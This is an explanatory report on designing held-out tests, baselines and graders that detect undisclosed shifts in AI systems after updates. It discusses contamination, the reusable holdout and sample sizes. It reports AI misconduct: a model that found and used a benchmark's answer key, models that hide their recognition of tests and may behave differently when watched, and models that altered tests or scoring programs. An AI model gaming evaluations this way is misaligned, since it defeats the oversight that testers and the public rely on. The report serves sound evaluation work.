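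The study used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each model first judged 500 health claims and 500 social media posts without any criteria, answering only REMOVE or ALLOW. The researchers then tested each model with a permissive rule and a strict rule separately. The zone for the permissive rule was everything the model had initially removed, and the zone for the strict rule was everything it had initially allowed. The override success rate is the share of cases in the zone on which the model reversed its decision.

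| Model and material | Permissive rule: share of cases in zone | Reversed | Strict rule: share of cases in zone | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 31.4% | 69.4% | 68.6% | 10.2% |
| Mistral, health claims | 62.0% | 80.0% | 38.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama, posts | 74.6% | 50.9% | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Mistral, posts | 82.8% | 73.4% | 17.2% | 58.1% |

Scoring all 500 cases would hide much of this. Under the permissive rule, Llama reversed 109 of the 157 health claims in the zone. If its other 343 decisions stayed the same, a tester who counted all 500 would report 90% compliance, even though the model failed to follow the rule in almost a third of the conflicts. An operator can therefore announce a policy, write it correctly into the system's instructions, and still run a system that follows a different one.

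The zones are too wide, though. According to the paper's table of labels, the strict health rule still allows true claims. Yet a true claim that Llama had allowed falls in the zone and counts as a failure if Llama keeps allowing it. Llama was right to reverse only 6.1% of its decisions on true claims. This weakens the finding but doesn't eliminate it, because Llama also reversed only 17.2% of its decisions to allow false claims.

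The researchers also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples labelled according to each rule. For Llama and the strict rule on posts, the override success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. The paper calls this a paradox, because training towards strictness made the model less strict. The paper's percentages for each class of post imply that the zone held 99 harmless posts and 28 hateful or offensive ones. With instructions alone, Llama removed 24 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts, but also 37 of the harmless ones. After fine-tuning, it removed 22 of the hateful or offensive posts and only 5 harmless ones. By the paper's labels, the training worked, raising the number of correct decisions from 86 to 116 out of 127.

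A tester can avoid this problem by deciding case by case what the new rule requires. Harmless posts then belong with the protected items, which the tester uses to check whether the new rule has affected cases it shouldn't.

The study has other limits. Barreto and colleagues wrote both rules after seeing how the models behaved, and a change record is supposed to prevent that. Both models are small and fairly old, and a one-word verdict is much simpler than a written answer. Three of the eight fine-tuning runs used just over 500 examples instead of the planned 1,500 because the researchers ran out of suitable ones.

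### What each baseline catches and misses

**Facts that outside records settle**, such as certified election results, court votes and the boiling points of chemicals, are the easiest baseline to defend. Checking answers against them catches plain falsehoods but can miss true answers that mislead by omission. Records also cover only what somebody chose to record, and a government that pressures its statistics office can corrupt them. Records are safer to use when their keepers gain nothing from the result.

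To test a system with **forecasts that later resolve**, the tester asks for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, then waits. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. No one can leak or train on an answer that does not exist yet. But the method is slow, and an operator may ship several updates before the questions resolve. Some batches of questions are also harder than others, so the old and new versions should forecast the same events. Forecasting skill is little evidence of accuracy about history or medicine, since a system with fresher news could forecast better while its account of the First World War got worse.

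A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 answers given with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. A calibration baseline catches a system that has become overconfident, which an accuracy test alone would miss. It cannot replace an accuracy test, because a system whose accuracy and stated confidence both fall from 90% to 80% is still perfectly calibrated.

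*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a useful check on any such measure. A benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. Calibration alone fails this check, because on yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a system that knows nothing and always claims 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

To test whether a system treats mirrored political questions equally, the tester asks for the best case for stricter gun laws and the best case for looser ones, then compares the answers for length, warnings and refusals. This catches lopsided treatment that no factual test would detect. But a system that became equally vague about both sides would pass. Some pairs also should not get matching answers, such as "Did the Democrat win?" and "Did the Republican win?", because only one of the candidates won.

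A mirrored test can also miss a bias because of the texts it uses. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a study whose design Loi registered publicly before collecting the data. Five chat systems and one automated evaluator rated the strength of fixed political arguments under different organisations' names, producing 2,976 usable ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when it carried the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it carried that of College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names, in that order. A test that used only the civil-rights text would have found near-equal treatment. Crossing every text with every source avoids this by showing whether the gap between sources depends on what the text argues.

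**The mix of cited sources** is easy to measure, because anyone can count the links on a page, but it is the hardest baseline to interpret, as research on Grokipedia shows.

### What a count of sources can show

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, measured an article's "epistemic profile", the share of its citations that goes to each of eight kinds of source. They took 1,000 of the most frequently revised articles on English Wikipedia, matched them by title with Grokipedia articles, and used an AI model to classify nearly 600,000 citations.

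News accounted for 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic sources made up about 27% and about 10%. Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as tweets and forum comments, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's, and its share of material from NGOs and think tanks was 2.7 times as large. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 34.0. Wikipedia had a larger share of academic citations in every broad subject area. The gap was widest in history and society, where academic works made up 36% of the citations in an average Wikipedia article and 14% in an average Grokipedia article. Still, many pairs of articles had similar citation profiles, and those for Switzerland and the iPod were nearly identical.

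None of this shows that Grokipedia is less accurate. Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages support the text, and they decline to treat Wikipedia as a standard. They also stress that their categories describe types of source, not quality. A government report can be wrong, for example, and a tweet can be the best evidence of what its author said.

The result also depends on how researchers count citations. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic domains among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most than among the 100 that Wikipedia cited most. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation by the work it named, so a book scanned by the Internet Archive counted as a book. They also collected their articles almost a year after Grokipedia's launch. A change record that protects "the share of academic sources" therefore has to include the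 counting rule, or each side can pick the rule that favors it.

For detecting capture, it is more relevant to compare Grokipedia with its own past. In 69 articles that the researchers collected in both November 2025 and September 2026, the share of citations going to news fell by 3.6 percentage points, while the density of citations hardly changed. None of the 69 articles cited Grokipedia itself in November, but by September the full set of 1,000 articles contained 269 such citations, in 29 articles. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at xAI, the company that runs Grokipedia, intended either change, because xAI does not document in enough detail how the system selects sources. A dated record of the intended sourcing policy would have settled the question.

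The invented corrections rule is meant to change the mix of sources, so the mix is a target for that rule and cannot be a protected baseline. The mix would be a good protected baseline for an update meant to change only the writing style.

### Baselines for the institutions that check

Sometimes the damage is to the people who check the answers. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, proposes a way to detect this in peer review, courts and schools. The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and it sets out four diagnostics:

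- **D1, throughput mismatch.** The volume of new material (V) grows faster than the capacity to check it (C), so R = dC/dt − dV/dt stays below zero.
- **D2, entropy decline.** Wording becomes less varied, and separate collections of text share more and more stock phrases.
- **D3, fatigue threshold.** F = L/(A × Q) passes a limit set from historical data. L is the load of recycled or machine-written material, A is the attention available for checking, and Q is how finely checkers can tell good work from bad.
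- **D4, attractor evidence.** The same arguments and citations recur more and more often, whether or not they lead back to a real source.

Like a change record, Singh's proposal sets the rules before researchers have the data. They must name their main measures and exclusions in advance, and a quarterly trend must last three or four quarters. Texts from before the AI era serve as a control. Singh would reject the whole model if any one of the four signs failed to appear, an unusually strict standard that makes the proposal easy to prove wrong.

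The paper proposes a method but analyses no data, and it leaves the preregistration and testing to a follow-up study. D1 also needs to be fixed before anyone uses it, because its result can depend on the choice of units. Suppose a journal's quarterly submissions grow by 200 and its reviewing time by 9,000 minutes. R is +8,800 if time is measured in minutes, which looks healthy, but 150 − 200 = −50 if it is measured in hours, which counts as a warning. The researchers would have to decide in advance how much time a proper review takes, and use that figure to convert one quantity into the other.

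Even with that fixed, the four diagnostics would not detect capture as defined here, because none of them involves an own-policy score. They would be more useful for warning that the experts behind a baseline can no longer check their own answer key.

### Whether a baseline is just someone else's policy

An operator accused of capture can reply that the tester's baseline is just another policy. This objection has considerable force. Kalaitzidis argues that every benchmark builds in a theory of what it measures, because someone has to decide what counts as evidence. Issues in Science and Technology adds that AI evaluations come from the same competitive industry as the systems they assess, so they are never fully external to it.

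Loi gives the most concrete version. Judging an argument without regard to who makes it is a policy like any other, even if it sounds neutral, and sometimes it is a bad one. When readers can't check a claim, the speaker's identity is evidence. A conservative think tank that argues for a carbon tax is going against its expected position, which may be a reason to take its argument more seriously. A tester who requires an argument to get the same rating whoever it is attributed to has ruled out giving it that extra weight.

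Every baseline involves choices, but baselines can still differ in how partisan they are, because they differ in who can change the answer once someone has chosen the question. If the question is how a court voted, neither the tester nor the operator can change the answer. The operator may call the question trivial, but it can't change the vote recorded by the court. Forecasts have the same advantage if both sides agree beforehand on what will count as the event happening.

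Many useful questions have no such record. For these, a tester can recruit raters from opposing political camps and keep a question only if a large majority of each camp accepts the answer. The tester has to count the camps separately. If all 50 raters on one side accept an answer and only 20 of 50 on the other do, the pooled figure is 70%, even though most of one side rejected the answer.

This method lets each camp veto questions. If half of one camp denies a certified election result, the question drops out of the test, so a system that starts denying the result loses no points. A reliable record, where one exists, should therefore override the raters.

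The tester should also publish the questions that the raters dispute, with each competing answer and the number of raters who chose it. Mehdizadeh and colleagues did something similar with their source categories. Two human coders agreed on 90% of the citations that two AI models had classified the same way, but on only 30% of those the models had classified differently. Readers can see from these figures which categories are reliable and which depend on the coder.

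None of these replies works for contested questions of value, such as whether the state should cap rents. Economists can study how a cap affects rents and construction, but their findings cannot settle how much sitting tenants matter compared with people still looking for a flat. If an update moves a system's answer from "usually not" to "usually", a tester can show that the answer changed and that the operator never announced it, but not that the answer became less accurate. Such a shift is therefore not capture under the working definition, even if a propagandist ordered it, which is a real weakness of the definition.

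Choosing which facts to test also involves values. A thousand questions about welfare fraud and a thousand about unpaid wages could both have flawless answer keys, and a system might get worse on only one set. The best available remedy is to let rival groups each contribute a set of questions and report the results separately. Issues in Science and Technology recommends the same approach for AI oversight in general, because a single score hides the trade-offs between its parts.

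### The US government's definition of neutrality

The US government has tried to write a standard of this kind for the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, instructs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles.

The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful about facts, to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A tester could turn most of that into protected baselines that measure accuracy on settled facts and calibration. Such a baseline would catch a failure the order cites, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

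The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids models from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The objection that a baseline is someone else's policy holds for this principle. The order's description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which a tester can check. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and people dispute how important these are and even whether they exist. A system that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias might satisfy the order's first principle and breach this one. An order that named only a right-wing dogma would have the same defect.

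Vendors can satisfy the order's neutrality principle by being open about the ideological judgements in their models, which resembles declaring a policy change. For instance, they can disclose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question.

The White House budget director's memo of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies how to apply the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo provides no test questions, scoring method or limit on how far the answers to a pair may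 differ. It lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A test that the vendor designs, runs and reports is not a protected baseline. The memo also stops short of recommending change records. It suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features, but does not recommend that anyone predict how those features will affect accuracy.

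A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, went further in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), it would have let the government run its own automated assessments and suspend systems that failed. Mondaq says the draft also required notice of changes and simultaneous access to old and new models. An agency could then put the same questions to both versions on the same day. But Mondaq found the draft ambiguous about how the government would evaluate compliance with the neutrality principles. The agency has since issued a clause for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it incorporates some public comments.

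## Building held-out tests that stay independent

The university library in the invented change record needs 1,000 protected questions that the operator cannot prepare for. These questions form a held-out test set, which nobody who trains, tunes or selects the system gets to see. Keeping the questions independent is harder than writing them, because every run of the test reveals a little about them.

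### From users' questions to a locked set

The library should start with questions people actually ask. Operators have the best records of these but seldom share them. One public substitute is WildChat, a set of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well it represents current use. They had recent OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of undesirable behaviour with those in OpenAI's private traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of behaviour linked to agentic use, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools.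 Fabricating facts was one of the six. WildChat is therefore a good source of realistic wording but a weak guide to how often a system makes things up. It also contains nothing about events after May 2024, so the library needs newer questions, perhaps from volunteers who donate their chat histories.

The library samples questions at random, removes personal details, and leaves spelling mistakes in. It then adds questions on rare cases, such as repealed laws, and scores those separately.

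For each question, one person writes down the answer, the outside record that settles it, the date they looked it up, the other wordings that count as correct, and the date the answer might expire. They do this before they see any output from the system, since a fluent wrong answer could sway them. A second person then answers the same question from the records without seeing the first person's answer. If the two cannot agree, they drop the question. The library should publish how many it dropped, because the disputed questions may also be the hard ones.

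Next, the library divides the questions into a practice set that the operator may see, a locked set, and a reserve for later. If it assigned questions one by one at random, near-copies could land in different sets. "Did the court strike down the rent law?" and "How did the judges vote on the rent law?" depend on the same ruling, so an operator that fixes the first in the practice set may also fix the second in the locked set. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), a personal blog post about software that recognises songs in concert recordings, describes this mistake. No pair of recordings appeared in both the training and test data, but the same performance could appear in a training pair and a test pair. The remedy was to keep all copies of a performance together, and whole concerts together for broader claims. The library can likewise group questions that share a fact, an event or a source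 document, and assign each group to a single set.

The library locks the test set by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It also fixes the scoring rules before the first run. A matching hash shows that the questions haven't changed, but someone may still have seen them. In the song project, an integrity check passed because a stored value matched a recalculated one, but both came from the same contaminated computation.

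Finally, for every access, the library logs who opened the set, which questions they used, which version they tested, who learned the result, and what anyone changed afterwards. People are most likely to leave out the last entry. According to *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, a test set stops being independent only for claims that its results have influenced, so the library could still use an opened set for an unrelated question. It needs the log to tell which questions are unrelated.

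### When the questions leak

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers reach the system. Usually someone posts the test online and a developer collects the page as training data, along with millions of others. The model can then repeat the answers without being any better at similar questions.

A system that searches the web can find a test's answers without having trained on them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and inferred from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark. It guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. The library should therefore keep its answers off the web until it retires the questions.

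To test a live system from outside, the library has to send its questions to the operator's servers, where the operator could store them. A contract can forbid training on them, but the library should still check. It could send 500 questions it has used before and 500 from the reserve, provided it originally assigned questions to the two groups at random. If the system does much better on the used questions, they have probably leaked. At about 85% accuracy, groups of this size would reliably reveal only a gap of 6 percentage points or more, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

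Contamination tends to hide capture, because leaked questions keep the baseline high while accuracy on everything else falls.

### Training for the task without seeing the questions

An operator can also prepare if it knows only what kinds of questions to expect. If the library always asks about court rulings and election results, the operator can improve its answers on those topics and let its medical answers get worse. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a model to score well, and the evaluator then chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

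If the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, provably no fixed, published list of tasks can guarantee that the developer builds the model that would serve society best. Drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool works better, because the developer then does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up. How well this works depends on what the developer expects. If it expects a broad test, it prepares broadly, and the benefit can extend to tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If it correctly guesses that the pool is narrow, hiding the pool achieves little.

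The developer also learns something about the pool from each round. If N tasks matter and the evaluator reveals k per round, then after t rounds the upper limit on the harm has reached kt/(kt + N) of its maximum. With 400 tasks and 10 revealed each round, that is 20% after 10 rounds and 50% after 40. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes each score noisier, since the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k. The evaluator can also keep adding kinds of questions that the pool lacks, which users' complaints and audits can help identify. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, which used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions, the harm kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its pool, but peaked and then shrank when it did.

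This is theory and simulation, so it does not show how often real developers behave this way. Secrecy also prevents the public from inspecting the test. As a reasonable compromise, the library could announce the broad baseline, as the change record does, keep the mix of topics secret, and publish questions once it retires them.

### When repeated looks at the score steer choices

Suppose the operator never sees a locked question but learns the score of every candidate version. It has 20 equally accurate candidates, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone will put the highest score about 1.3 points above the mean of the 20, on average. If the operator ships that version, its score could hide almost half of a 3-point fall in accuracy.

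Luck can produce much larger errors when people make many choices this way. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. They selected the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlations also appeared in the held-out half, and combined them into a prediction rule. With 500 attributes selected, the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out records, because the selection had picked out coincidences that the two halves shared.

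Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. It answers questions about the locked set while giving away as little as possible. Applied to the library's test, it would work like this:

1. The library chooses a threshold of, say, 2 points and a budget of 10 corrections.
2. The operator submits a version, and the library's program scores it on both the practice set and the locked set.
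3. The program adds random noise to the threshold and compares it with the gap between the two scores.
4. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, the program reports the practice score, which the operator already knows.
5. If the gap is larger, the program reports the locked score with a little noise added, and the budget falls by one.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering and the library needs a new locked set.

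For example, if a version scores 88.0% on the practice set and 87.2% on the locked set, the program would probably return 88.0%. If the next version scores 93.0% and 87.5%, its gains don't carry over to the locked set, so the program might return 87.8% and reduce the budget to nine.

The noise stops the operator from working out individual answers. Without it, an operator could change one answer at a time and watch for the reply to flip. In symbols, let P be the practice score, H the locked score and T the threshold. The program reveals the locked score if

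|H − P| > T + γ + η

and then reports H + ξ. It draws all three noise terms from Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak at zero. Their scales are 2σ for γ, 4σ for η and σ for ξ, where σ sets the overall amount of noise. It draws a new η for every query, but a new γ only after a correction. (The introduction to the 2015 paper has the program add noise to the training score at this step. The pseudocode uses the held-out score, which is the one the analyst needs.)

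In the experiment with random labels, this method estimated the rule's accuracy to within its 4-point threshold. The mathematical guarantee is harder to obtain. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 3 points and a 5% chance of failure, the main term in the required number of questions is about 8,400, before multiplying by a constant and a factor for the budget. A library with 1,000 hand-checked questions could still use the method with settings looser than the proof requires, as Dwork and colleagues did, but its maintainers should not claim the guarantee.

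The method is most useful to an operator's own testing team, which may compare dozens of candidates before a release. An outside tester can more simply test only the version that ships and report the score afterwards. Neither approach protects against leaked questions or training for the task.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability may not behave differently during tests, but if it does, testers can trust the results less.

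Many models can recognise a test when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in an ordinary test, because the researchers told the models what to look for.

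Models also appear to recognise tests without being prompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic read a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. But models seldom mention that they recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of 11 out of 15 models showed awareness less than 5% of the time in every condition. A tester who searches the reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss most cases.

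Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises findings on both sides. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

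Much of this research concerns refusals and covert actions. The effect on factual questions is probably smaller, because suspecting a test cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. But a system might search longer or check its sources more carefully if it suspects a test, so the library should measure the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues define it as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the score in test-like conditions and P_D the score on the same tasks in conditions like ordinary use. An average over both conditions cannot reveal it. A system that is right every time in a test and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that is right half the time in both.

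To test for capture, the tester needs to know whether the difference between a model's scores on exam-style questions and on the same facts in users' own words changed between versions. Suppose version 41 scores 91% on both, while version 42 scores 91% on the exam-style questions and 84% on the users' wording. A tester who used only exam-style questions would report no change.

The best defence against a model recognising a test is to make the test resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that signs of test awareness were about as common in these simulations as in real traffic, and much rarer than in traditional evaluations. The method still underestimated one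 fault in GPT-5.4, in which the model used its search tool as a calculator, by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live system. Realistic questions are therefore not enough if the system's tools behave differently during the test.

Outside testers can copy much of this. They should avoid multiple-choice questions and instructions such as "answer in one word", and spread the questions over time. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looks depends partly on which model wrote the earlier replies, so opening messages are safer than long borrowed conversations.

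Held-out tests should also use the same settings that users get. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, then tested whether it would turn down power or resources it didn't need. It did so 30.4 points less often than a version trained on good advice when step-by-step reasoning was off, but only 1.2 points less often, a difference within the noise, when reasoning was on. Operators sometimes reduce reasoning to save money, so a test with full reasoning could miss a fault that users encounter.

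### How many questions to ask

The number depends on whether the tester asks both versions the same questions. If so, each question serves as its own control, and only questions on which the versions differ provide information about the change. Let δ be the fall that the tester wants to detect, and ψ the share of questions on which exactly one version is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions is

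n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With δ = 0.03 and ψ = 0.10, n is about 870. At these values, only the old version is right on 6.5% of the questions, and only the new version is right on 3.5%.

If each version gets its own sample of questions, the number per version is

n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / δ²

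where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. For a fall from 85% to 82%, this is about 2,400 questions each, or 4,800 in all.

The table gives the number needed when both versions answer the same questions, rounded to the nearest five.

| Questions on which one version is right and the other wrong | 2-point fall | 3-point fall | 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 435 | 155 |
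| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 625 |

A small pilot can estimate ψ. Part of ψ is randomness, because a model may answer differently when asked again. Kaplan cites a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. Running the old version twice measures this noise and checks the procedure, since the average difference between the runs should be zero. The old and new versions should also run side by side, because in Kaplan's experiments, results for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the fall the library wants to detect.

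Showing that a fall exceeds a margin is harder than detecting a fall. The invented change record allows correct answers to fall by up to 3 points. If the true fall is exactly 3 points, the measured fall will exceed the margin only about half the time, however many questions the library asks. With about 870 questions and ψ at 10%, the true fall must be about 6 points for the library to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the margin.

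Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and related questions are not. If an update makes the system misread one court ruling, every question about that ruling may go wrong together. With groups of m related questions, the tester has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation, within a group, between the changes from one version to the next. Suppose the library writes six versions of each question and ρ is 0.6. The multiplier is 4, so it needs about 3,480 prompts, which cover 580 different questions. If it ignores the problem and sends 870 prompts covering 145 questions, it has the equivalent of about 218 independent ones and will reliably detect only falls of 6 points or more. Adding new questions therefore does more than rewording old ones. When analysing the results, the library should resample whole groups to calculate its margin of error, as Kaplan did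 with six paraphrases of each question.

### Replacing stale questions

Some test questions go out of date when a mayor loses office or a court reverses a ruling, and others leak. The library has to replace them, but the new ones may be harder, so a drop in the score from 88% to 80% could come from the new questions rather than a change in the system.

If the operator keeps the old version available, the library can run both versions on the new set and compare them directly. If the old version is gone, it needs anchor items, which are questions that appear in both the old and new sets. The new version's estimated score on the old set is

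old version's score on the old set + (new version's anchor score − old version's anchor score)

Suppose the old version scored 88% on the old set and 86% on the anchors, and the new version scores 80% on the new set and 84% on the anchors. The new version's estimated score on the old set is 88 + (84 − 86) = 86%. Of the apparent 8-point fall, 6 points come from harder questions and 2 from the system.

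This works only if there are many anchors and they have the same mix of topics and difficulty as the rest of the test. With 200 anchors and ψ at 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 2-point fall could easily be noise. Detecting a 3-point fall through anchors alone would take about 870 of them, by the same formula as before. The library can keep that many by replacing no more than 130 of its 1,000 questions at a time.

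Anchors stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. The library can check for leaks by keeping a copy of an open model, which nobody can update or train on the questions, and running it on both the anchors and the new questions each time. If that model scores 2 points lower on the new questions than on the anchors, but the system under test scores 8 points lower, the anchors may have leaked. The gap could also mean that the system has got worse on recent topics, so the library should test it with fresh questions on the anchors' topics before deciding. In any case, it should retire the oldest anchors first.

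## Scoring answers without using the system's own standards

The library has to mark the system's answers to the locked questions. A simple program can check a short answer such as "six votes to three" against the key. Longer answers are harder to check, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's answers. If the judge model applies the same standards as the system, it will mark captured answers as correct.

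The search engine in the example began to write that views on a settled court ruling differ. A judge model whose instructions ask for balance may give that summary full marks. A judge model with neutral instructions can make the same mistake if both models learned the falsehood from the same web pages. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, cites earlier studies in which models favoured output from their own family, and so requires a judge from a different family. This helps, but models from rival companies still learn from much of the same text.

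A biased judge can hide a large fall in accuracy. Let p be the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose true accuracy falls from 91% in the old version of a system to 84% in the new one, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers from both versions, measured accuracy falls from 87.4% to 81.4%, which is close to the true drop. But if the judge shares the new version's policy and accepts 50% of that version's wrong answers, measured accuracy rises from 87.4% to 87.8%. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's marks for each version separately, because a mixed sample could hide the difference.

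The system must also be unable to tamper with the grader. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that scoring has to resist gaming by the models being tested, and cites cases in which models that could run code tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring program.

### Two marks for every answer

The library can score each answer twice, once for how well it follows the operator's policy and once for how well the evidence supports it. Answers that follow the policy but lack support matter most for detecting capture. If their share rises from 4% to 11% after an update, the library can begin its investigation with those answers.

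Tempest-Walters proposed this kind of double scoring for professionals who consult AI and tried it on 19 fictional rheumatology cases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote a treatment plan for every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave each plan two grades of high, medium or low. The policy grade measured whether the recommended treatment matched the European guideline for the disease. The evidence grade measured whether the studies behind that guideline supported the plan's factual claims. The two grades differed for 51% of the 57 plans.

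Some of that difference is noise. When the judge regraded the same plans, 16% of its policy grades and 19% of its evidence grades changed. Random errors of that size would make two otherwise identical grades differ for about 18% of plans, so they do not account for most of the 51%.

Systematic error is a bigger worry, because both grades relied on the same document. A true claim based on a newer trial would count as unsupported. This may be why the specialists had a slightly lower average evidence grade than GPT-4, even though 68% of their plans were graded high on policy, compared with 47% of GPT-4's. Tempest-Walters attributes the specialists' evidence grades to brief justifications and to treatments whose support lay outside the guideline. The paper calls the trial a demonstration, not a validation, and no independent experts checked the judge's grades. The trial therefore shows that the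 policy and evidence grades can differ, but not that either is correct.

The library should therefore use separate graders for policy and evidence. The policy grader gets the answer and the rule but not the key, while the evidence grader gets the answer and the outside record but not the rule. To check that the evidence grader is independent, the library can add the operator's policy to that grader's instructions on a trial run and confirm that its marks don't change.

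### Cross-scoring the versions

Operators sometimes change their grader and their system at the same time. Suppose the search engine's average grade rose from 78 to 90 in a release that also changed the rubric, the written grading instructions that the operator's judge follows. To separate the effects of the two changes, the library can grade the saved answers from both versions under the old rubric, the new rubric and its own answer key.

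| | Old rubric | New rubric | Library's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 78 | 89 | 91% |
| New version | 77 | 90 | 84% |

The operator compared 78 with 90 and announced a gain of 12 points. But the old version would have scored 89 under the new rubric, so 11 of those points came from the grader and only 1 from the system. In symbols, if S(v, g) is the score of version v under grader g,

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

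The first bracket is the change in the system, and the second is the change in the grader. The split depends slightly on which rubric the tester uses to compare the versions. Under the old rubric, the system got 1 point worse, and switching to the new rubric added 13 points. If the two rubrics give very different splits, the library should publish both.

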